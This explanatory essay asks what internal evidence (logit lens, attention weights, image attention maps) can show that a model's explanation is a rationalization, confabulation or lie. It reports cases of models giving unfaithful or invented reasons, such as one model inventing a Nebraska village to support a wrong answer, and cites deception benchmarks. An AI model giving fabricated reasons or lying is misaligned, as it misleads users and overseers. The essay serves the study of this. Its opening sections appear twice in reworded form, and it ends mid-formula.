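# What internal evidence can justify calling a model's explanation a rationalization?

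## What the charge of rationalization asserts

An AI model's explanation of its answer is a *rationalization* if the stated reasons did not cause the answer and the model gives them in place of the actual causes. Some researchers who accuse a model of rationalizing rely only on its behaviour. Others cite measurements of its internal states, but how much those measurements can prove is less clear than it seems.

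In an invented example used throughout, a user shows a photograph of a red traffic light to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model answers "green" and explains that the lower lamp is lit. A researcher examines the model's internal states and finds that an outside procedure can recover the colour red from them. This finding supports only one of the several claims contained in the conclusion that the model saw the red light, answered "green" anyway and made up a reason.

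### Inside the model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision-language model also turns patches of the image into similar items. For each position in this sequence, the model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to it. The vector for one position at one layer is called an *activation*. Within a layer, attention carries information between positions by giving each position a weighted sum of vectors from the others. In the output step, after the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to get a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

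The *logit lens* applies this output step early. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ from a middle layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it came from the last one:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The result ranks the tokens the model would favour if computation stopped at that layer. The method comes from nostalgebraist's post *interpreting GPT* (2020), which tried it on GPT-2. After the words "model with 175", an earlier layer ranked "million" first, and later layers ranked a comma first. The correct continuation was "billion". The method works because each layer adds to the vector it receives, which tends to keep vectors from different depths in a common format. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two other language models, BLOOM and GPT Neo.

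Suppose the lens ranks "red" first at layer 20 of the traffic-light model and "green" first at the end. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), the tokens that the lens reads out are at most information that can be recovered from the activation, and the model may or may not go on to use that information. The change from "red" to "green" is therefore not enough to show that the model knew the truth and then changed its story.

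A model can explain an answer before or after giving it. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next, so this text can help cause the answer, but it does not always do so. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) records a response in which a Gemini model's chain of thought concluded that a document was wrong, but its answer followed the document anyway. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it and can only describe, correctly or incorrectly, what did.

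### Five claims

To make the accusation concrete, suppose that before asking about the light the user had remarked that the cars ahead were already moving. The accuser may then be making any or all of these claims:

1. The information was inside the model when it answered. (Something in the activations distinguished red from green.)
2. Something the explanation leaves out brought about the answer. (The remark about the cars did.)
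3. The explanation omits or contradicts that cause. (It mentions a lamp and no cars.)
4. The stated reasons did not bring about the answer. (Nothing the model computed about the lower lamp made a difference to "green".)
5. For a lie, the model represented its statement as false and made it in order to mislead.

Claims 2 to 4 make up the charge of rationalization. Claim 1 is not part of the definition. I suspect it appears so often in the accusation because it is the easiest of the five to establish from internal evidence.

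## What the charge of rationalization asserts

A *rationalization* is an explanation in which a model gives reasons that did not produce its answer in place of what did. Some researchers who accuse a model of rationalizing rely only on its behaviour. Others cite measurements of its internal states, but it is harder than it looks to tell how much those measurements can prove.

In an invented example used throughout, a user shows a photograph of a red traffic light to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model answers "green" and explains that the lower lamp is lit. A researcher then finds that a procedure outside the model can recover the colour red from the model's internal states. The conclusion that the model saw the red light, answered "green" anyway and made up a reason combines several claims, and the researcher's finding supports only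 one of them.

### Inside the model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision-language model also turns patches of the image into similar items. For each position in this sequence, the model computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to it. The vector at one layer for one position is called an *activation*. Within each layer, attention carries information between positions by giving each position a weighted sum of vectors from the others. In the output step, after the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to get a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

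The *logit lens* applies this output step early. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ from a middle layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it came from the last one:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The result ranks the tokens the model would favour if computation stopped at that layer. The method comes from nostalgebraist's post *interpreting GPT* (2020), which tried it on GPT-2. In one example, the text was "model with 175" and the correct next word was "billion". An earlier layer ranked "million" first, and later layers settled on a comma. The method works because each layer adds to the vector it receives, which tends to keep vectors from different depths in a common format. That does not hold for every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo.

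Suppose the lens ranks "red" first at layer 20 of the traffic-light model and "green" first at the end. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, the tokens that the lens reads out are at most information recoverable from the activation, which the model may or may not go on to use. These readings alone therefore don't establish that the model knew the truth and then changed its answer.

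A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Because every token the model writes becomes input for the next, this text can help cause the answer, but it doesn't have to. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) records a response in which a Gemini model's chain of thought concluded that a document was wrong, but its answer followed the document. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have caused it and can only describe, correctly or not, what did.

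### Five claims

To make the accusation concrete, suppose that before asking about the light the user had remarked that the cars ahead were already moving. The accuser may then be making any or all of these claims:

1. The information was inside the model when it answered. (Something in the activations distinguished red from green.)
2. Something the explanation leaves out brought about the answer. (The remark about the cars did.)
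3. The explanation omits or contradicts that cause. (It mentions a lamp and no cars.)
4. The stated reasons did not bring about the answer. (Nothing the model computed about the lower lamp made a difference to "green".)
5. For a lie, the model represented its statement as false and made it in order to mislead.

Claims 2 to 4 together make up the charge of rationalization. Claim 1 is not part of the definition, though it is the easiest to support with evidence from inside the model.

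An explanation can mention a cause without admitting that it influenced the answer, so deciding whether the explanation omits a cause takes some care. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers placed a hint in a model's reasoning text that led it to drop an expected name, such as Einstein's, from an answer, then asked the model why the name was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it repeated the substance of the hint and gave it as the reason. They classed a specific but different story as fabricated, and a vague reply that named no cause as evasive. By this standard, the traffic-light model would have to write that it answered "green" because of the remark, not just note that the cars were moving.

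Claims 2 and 4 are about what would have happened under other conditions, so testing them means changing the conditions. A researcher can delete the remark and see whether the answer changes to "red", or black out the lower lamp and see whether it stays "green". Neither test requires access to the model's internals.

### Errors, gaps, confabulations and lies

A *faithful explanation* correctly reports what produced the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025), which takes the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg, contrasts it with a merely plausible explanation, which convinces a reader but may have nothing to do with the computation. "The lower lamp is lit" is a very plausible reason for "green", and it would be just as plausible whatever had produced the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about models that give fluent psychological reasons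 for people's choices. A model may generate such a rationale without having identified where the decision came from.

An explanation can be faithful and still be wrong about the world. Suppose sunlight glinted off the lower lens of a traffic light, and the model computed that the lower lamp was lit and answered "green" on that basis. If it explains that the lower lamp was lit, both the answer and the explanation are wrong about the street, but the explanation gives the true cause of the answer, so this is plain error rather than rationalization.

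The user's remark about moving cars could instead lead the model to represent the lower lamp as lit, and that representation could then produce the answer "green". The explanation leaves out the remark, but the reason it gives did help cause the answer, so claim 4 fails and the explanation is only incomplete. Deleting the remark would change the answer to "red" both here and in a true rationalization, so that test cannot distinguish the two. Examining the model's internals could distinguish them, provided the researcher alters the representation of the lamp and does not merely detect it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, draws a similar line between fabricated justifications and omissions such as skipped steps or unstated assumptions.

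*Confabulation* is a false explanation from a model that has no internal representation of the true one. Suppose a model answers "green" to a question about a traffic light because most such questions in its training data had that answer. Its activations don't represent this pattern as the reason, and its explanation is the kind of thing people write about green lights. The explanation also fits the definition of rationalization, but calling it confabulation adds that the model had no truer account to withhold. The term comes from neuropsychology, where it describes patients with certain brain lesions who explain their behaviour confidently, coherently and falsely, and who believe what they say (*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, 2026).

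*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* applies the word "confabulation" to language models. It measures how often the chain of thought claimed independent knowledge of a wrong answer, across 2,763 responses in which models had followed a wrong answer supplied by the researchers. Llama 4 Maverick was the outlier at 15.2%, or about 9% after correction. To support a false link between The Hague and Douglas County, it reported finding a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. That claim is plainly invented, but confabulation in the strict sense also requires that something be missing inside the model, and failing to read it out of the activations does not prove that it is missing.

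A *lie* is a more serious charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a liar states something to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. Neither silence nor a true statement meant to mislead is a lie on this definition, so a model that only leaves out the remark about the cars has not lied. A model would be lying if, for example, its operator had instructed it to misreport the colour, it represented the light as red, and it answered "green" so that the user would believe it. To lie about its *reasons*, the model would also have to represent the instruction as the cause of its answer. Having the instruction somewhere in its activations would not be enough.

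Researchers disagree about how to establish either half of claim 5. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that answer stays consistent. They ask for the answer three times in neutral terms and compare it with what the model states under a prompt that creates an incentive to lie. By this test, the original traffic-light model is merely inaccurate, because it answered "green" to a neutral question (assuming it would keep giving that answer). A researcher who equates belief with whatever the activations encode would reach the opposite verdict about the same model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) concedes that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something.

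Intent is even harder to establish. Ren and colleagues write it into their scenarios and do not check for it separately. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) supplies it through the instructions, for example by casting the model as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. *Telling FIBS* leaves it aside and looks only for "knowing falsehoods", and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception without it because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Where these definitions do include "in order to mislead", the intent comes from the experimental set-up.

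### Evidence that was present but unused

Being able to recover "red" from the activations does not show that the model used it. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can hold information that later computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. Internal information is *used* when changing it alone would change the output. If "red" went unused, swapping it for another colour inside the model would have left the answer at "green". In that case "red" did not cause the answer, and an explanation that omits it does not hide a cause. The finding therefore leaves claim 2 without support, even though claim 1 is true.

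A representation of red, if the model used it in the ordinary way, would push the answer towards "red". This weakens the charge further, because the representation is then a poor candidate for the hidden cause of "green", and whoever brings the charge must still identify that cause. The exception is the lying model, whose operator told it to misreport the colour. It has to use the true colour to avoid naming it, so changing "red" to "green" inside the model should change the answer.

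An explanation that ignores the lit upper lamp leaves out contrary evidence, which makes it a bad argument about the photograph. It can still be an honest report of what produced the answer, because such a report need not list information that had no effect. The accuser has a better objection, which is that it is hard to show the model didn't use the information. A model may hold the same information in several places, and Barez and colleagues warn that erasing it from one can leave behaviour unchanged because the model still uses another.

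### The human precedent

Psychologists showed, without looking inside the brain, that people misreport the causes of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asking 52 passers-by which was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it. Since the pairs were identical, no real difference in knit or sheerness could have decided the choice, so the design goes a long way towards establishing claim 4 as well as claims 2 and 3.

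Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a model with a cue in its prompt. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Across eight such cues, the memorised pairs doubled the rate of the target response (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They wrote instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. So they remembered the cue but did not recognise that it had affected their answers.

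The same figures show that some students in the group misreported, but not which ones. If the rate went from 10% to 20%, roughly half of the cued students who gave the target word would presumably have given it anyway, and for them "My mother uses Tide" may have been the truth. A researcher can check individual cases more easily with a model, because the same model can answer the same question again without the cue.

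Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, rather than by remembering how they chose. Their best evidence is that observers who only read a description of an experiment made much the same causal judgments as the participants. In an older study they cite, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. He set one cord swinging as a hint, and most then thought of using a pendulum. Some had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any role. On Nisbett and Wilson's view, an explanation can still be correct if the real cause happens to be the plausible one.

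They acknowledged that some subjects may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more than the cue. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision process, when introspection should concern the process itself. This objection may well defend introspection, but it does little to defend a model accused of rationalizing, because that accusation is about causes.

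In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that a person who rationalizes acts first, then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. For example, an infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct, with no belief about heights, may then infer from the movement that heights are dangerous. The belief didn't cause the movement, but it is true and will be useful later. Cushman calls such a rationalization a "useful fiction" because it moves information from instincts, habits and social norms into a form that reasoning can use.

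Cushman distinguishes this from two other explanations of why people rationalize: that they are trying to infer the true causes of their own behaviour, and that they want to look good to an audience. As evidence that rationalization changes more than self-description, he cites experiments in which people who had chosen between two similarly valued objects chose the same one more often afterwards. In a reply to Cushman, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford disputes the size of the phenomenon. If Cushman is right, though, a rationalization need not cover up earlier, truer reasons, because there may have been none. Likewise, an accuser who expects to find a concealed judgment behind "green" might instead find a habit from training.

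## The debate over attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are among the easiest internal measurements to collect, because a model computes them whenever it processes a text. Each layer contains several parallel *attention heads*, each of which computes a weighted sum over input positions. An attention weight is the share that one position gets in that sum. Researchers often colour the words of a text by weight and present the result as showing what the model relied on. In the traffic-light example, an accuser might find a large weight on the user's remark about the cars and conclude that the remark was the real reason for "green". Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights support such conclusions.

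### Weights and the vectors they multiply

From the activation at each position, a head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, all of them vectors. To update position $i$, it multiplies that position's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ it can read, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

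Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value from position $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. What a position contributes is the product of its weight and its vector, and a map of the weights leaves the vector out.

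Suppose an attention head in the traffic-light model can read from three other positions to update the one from which the model will write its answer. Suppose also that the first number in each vector pushes the answer towards "green" and the second towards "red".

| Position | Weight | Vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.70 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.07, 0.07) | 0.10 |
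| Upper lamp | 0.20 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| The word "moving" | 0.10 | (3, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 |

The marker gets 70% of the attention weight and contributes least. The upper lamp gets twice the weight of "moving" but counts against the answer the model gave, which the weights can't show because they are always positive. "Moving" provides most of the support for "green" and has the smallest weight of the three.

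A long vector can also have no effect on the answer. If the marker's vector had a third entry of 5, the marker would add 3.5 to the head's output, far more than anything else in the table. But if no later layer used that entry, the answer would stay the same.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the short-vector case in BERT, an early transformer from Google, when they ran it on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives large weights to a separator token that marks where a paragraph ends, although earlier work had found that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. The separator's vectors were shorter where its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so a word's weight barely predicts the length of the vector it multiplies.

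### Changing the weights in trained classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of small text models. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, followed by one attention layer that combines the network's output vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news articles and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

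Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and the change in output after deleting the word. For each text they ranked the words by weight and by importance and computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the tasks, the average τ ran from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the BiLSTM lowers agreement because it mixes the words before attention is applied, so a weight on the vector at a word such as "waste" is partly a weight on the rest of the review.

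Low agreement between importance measures does not show which one is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an objection by Neely and colleagues. They found little correlation among a range of importance measures and argued that agreement is a poor test unless one of the measures is nearly ideal. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as ground truth, but they found that gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

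Their other experiment kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. For each text they searched for a new set of weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the original $\alpha$, on condition that the prediction $\hat y$ hardly moved:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)) \le \epsilon$$

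JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for weights on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. The permitted change $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights on that review changed the score by a median of 0.006.

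Discharge summaries that indicated diabetes were an exception, since changing the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few telltale words decide those cases. Elsewhere, the result undermines inferring a cause from an attention map, because the model would have made the same prediction with a map that highlighted "was". The result leaves open whether the word "waste" influenced that prediction, since the BiLSTM may already have copied information about "waste" into the vectors of other words.

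Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. Their models classified questions by topic and predicted review ratings. The main design applied attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they intervened on the sentence weights. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different class. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight for comparison. In 7.6% to 12.2% of cases, depending on the dataset, removing the largest weight changed the decision but removing the random one did not. In 84.2% to 89.6%, neither removal changed it.

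So the largest weight matters more than a random one, but usually not enough to change the answer. This is probably due in part to repetition, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Even if removing one sentence doesn't change the decision, the decision may still depend on information that sentence shares with others. Barez and colleagues warn about a similar problem with duplicated information.

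Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the decision changed. Removing them in order of attention weight usually changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them at random. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance.

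### The reply: trained weights are not arbitrary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. They write that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second set of weights that gives the same prediction does not make the original set false. A binary classifier reduces a film review, 179 tokens long on average, to a single number, and many different weightings of those tokens produce the same number.

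They also object that Jain and Wallace separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them. The model learned its weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace made up new ones separately for each text. No one had shown that a single trained model would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter offer four tests, which they ran on BiLSTM classifiers. In one, they fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. If performance hardly drops, the model didn't need attention and its attention weights are not worth interpreting. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news datasets. They therefore excluded both news datasets from the debate.

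Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On short film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they already varied a great deal between ordinary models, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

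They then asked whether the weights would be useful to a different model. They built a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours and made it combine the words using weights from elsewhere. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
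| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. This test shows that they pick out words that are informative about the correct label, but not that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on those words.

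The last row of the table comes from the remaining test, in which they trained a whole new model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This partly worked. On full film reviews, one such model's weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 and its F1 score was as good. For most datasets, though, a given difference in weights changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested, and the simple network mostly performed poorly when given the new weights.

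The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. They defend attention partly by arguing that an explanation may be useful even if it is only plausible. This argument does not help someone accusing a model of rationalizing, because the accusation is that the model gave a plausible reason that did not produce its answer.

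### Why not measure influence directly?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that most people in this debate wanted to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that other methods exist for that purpose. Occlusion blanks out a word and measures how far the score falls. *Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the vector that represents the word, because a model may be sensitive to changes at a position even if the word there contributed little. These input-attribution methods generally follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along the way. They also need little code or compute, since a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

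Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that these methods have limits. Blanking out a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may fall for that reason alone. Some of the methods have given unreliable results, and no list of scores for single words can fully describe how a deep network combined them. They argue only that attention has no advantage for this purpose, and I find that argument hard to answer.

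Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the relation mathematically for a model simple enough to analyse, with one attention layer of several heads and a final layer that produces a score. For a model with a single head, the gradient of the score $f$ with respect to the input vector $e_t$ of word $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^\top q$$

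where $W_k$ and $W_v$ produce the keys and values, $v_t$ is the word's value, $q$ is the query and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. The first term is the word's influence through the vector it carries. The second is its influence through the weights, since changing a word also changes how much attention it gets. Both contain $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why attention and gradients agree to some extent in shallow models. Both also contain $W_\ell$, which no map of attention weights takes into account and which can turn a positive weight into a negative influence.

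They carried out a similar analysis for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. The main part of a word's LIME score is proportional to

$$W_\ell(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t})$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. If $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the weight $\alpha_t$ drops out, however large it is. This is the case in which a later layer discards what attention delivered.

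Lopardo and colleagues compared several methods on a sentiment analysis example. All of them gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive classification. Attention alone ranked "popular" highest. The researchers caution that their formulas may not hold for deeper models with more complicated layers.

### From small classifiers to transformers

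The percentages from 2019 describe classifiers with few possible answers, and they probably overstate how freely one could rearrange attention in a current language model. Such a model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so fewer arrangements of attention produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that even in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffled weights preserved answers less well when the task was answering questions about news articles, the most open-ended one tested.

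Attention also has a different role in transformers than in the BiLSTM classifiers, where the recurrent network had already carried information between words and attention was sometimes unnecessary. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which random weights barely affected text classification, while equal weights substantially reduced a translation model's performance. If a researcher blocked all attention to the user's remark about the cars, in every layer, the remark could not affect the traffic-light model's answer, which is consistent with the 2019 results.

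The mixing problem does carry over, and depth makes it worse. In a model with dozens of layers, the vector at the word "moving" may contain information that earlier layers brought there from the photograph. A late head with a large weight on "moving" might then be collecting information about the lamp's colour. Such a model also has hundreds or thousands of heads to summarise, and Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging across heads can give a very different map from taking the largest weight.

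Large attention weights on very short vectors are now common. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start-of-text token, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Softmax, the formula that produces the weights, makes them add up to 1, so a head must assign weight even when no token is useful to it. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors at the first position in five open models and found that they were typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when one has just occurred and otherwise to the start-of-text token. In that head, the apostrophe has the longest vector and the start-of-text token has the shortest.

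Weight on a sink still has an effect because it leaves less for the other positions. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start-of-text token from Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the rest of the model's activations much more. A short vector may also have a direct effect. According to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), the sink adds much the same vector to the output at every position. Neither effect makes the start-of-text token a reason for any particular answer.

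*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sink in models with a gate after each head that can shrink the head's output depending on the input. The absence of a sink should make their attention maps easier to read, but the gate is another factor that the attention weights don't show.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in small transformers, which raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. This did not measurably improve predictions by GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A larger Llama model showed early signs of harm, and the effects on a fourth model roughly cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries, however, did improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya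 infer that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they get. The evidence is thin, because they confirmed the rise in attention only over a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern much longer distances.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which models obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which they used it anyway. In the situations where failures were most common, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 both times. Because the weights were nearly the same in both cases, they are not evidence that the model failed by ignoring the prohibition or fixing on the forbidden word, as someone who saw only the failures might have concluded.

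Attention weights can still help predict influence. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention features to predict the effect of removing a region of an image, and argues that this can work because the weights control how much of the region's information gets through. But researchers have to check such predictions by removing the regions.

### Attention and the five claims

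Suppose a late head in the traffic-light model gives a weight of 0.6 to the part of the image with the upper lamp. Information could then flow from there to the answer, but the weight does not show that the vector at that position encodes red. It therefore does not establish even claim 1, that the colour was inside the model. To test that claim, the researcher has to examine the vector itself.

A weight of 0.6 on "moving" would also be weak evidence for claim 2, that the remark caused the answer. The vector might be short, a later layer might discard it, or it might push towards "red". Assessing claim 3, that the explanation omits the cause, requires checking the explanation's wording and knowing the cause, which the weight does not identify.

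A low attention weight on the lower lamp does not establish claim 4, that the lamp cannot have been the model's reason. A small weight can still have a large effect if it multiplies a long vector, and information about the lamp may have reached the answer through another position in an earlier layer. Bastings and Filippova also describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues for training models to put little weight on chosen words while demonstrably relying on them. Only weights of exactly zero along every route would rule the lamp out, and softmax never produces an exact zero. Such zeros occur only where the model's design prevents one position from reading another, as when a language model cannot read later text.

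Claim 5, that the model is lying, requires that the model represent its statement as false. An attention weight is a single number between 0 and 1 and cannot contain such a representation, so researchers have to look for one in the activations.

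## Attention maps and heat maps in models that read images

Researchers can display a vision-language model's attention weights as bright patches on the image. Such maps are more persuasive than coloured text. If the upper lamp of a traffic light is bright on the map and the model answers "green", the model seems to have seen the red light and ignored it. The weaknesses raised in the 2019 debate over text classifiers apply here too. Image maps have a further weakness, because a region contains many facts and the model may have extracted only some of them.

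### Attention on the right region, and a wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tested whether models attend to the right part of an image even when they answer a question about it wrongly. They used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the part of each image that contains the answer, such as a line on a receipt. They counted an image patch as evidence if it overlapped a box. For each layer, they compared the average attention on evidence patches with the average on other patches, separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong.

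In early layers, most of the attention went to the text of the question. Deeper layers attended more to the image and concentrated on the boxed regions, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues also measured how well each layer's attention located the evidence in 100 sample questions. In the four best layers of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, an evidence patch got more attention than another patch of the same image about 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

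Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. They suggest that associations between words sometimes override the image. In one example, a model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in training text.

"Perceive" is too strong a word for what they measured, since attention weights don't show what the attended vectors contain. An attention head can find a traffic light by matching the words "traffic light" in the question with patches that look like one, without using the colour. Likewise, a head can find the line on a receipt that contains "Total" without reading the figure next to it. Whether a model perceives small details is especially doubtful. LLaVA-1.5, for example, turns every image into 576 patches, so a distant traffic light may fill only one or two.

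The comparison also averages over many wrong answers. The model may have attended to the evidence for some of them and not for others, so we can't tell from the average what happened in a particular case.

### What the gain from highlighting proves

Liu and colleagues have a second argument. If the models already locate the evidence, pointing it out to them should improve their answers. They selected the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the human boxes and averaged the attention of those layers into one map for each new image. They then removed isolated bright patches, blurred the map and used it to darken the rest of the image:

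$$\hat{I}_{ij} = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{e}_{ij}\big)\, I_{ij}$$

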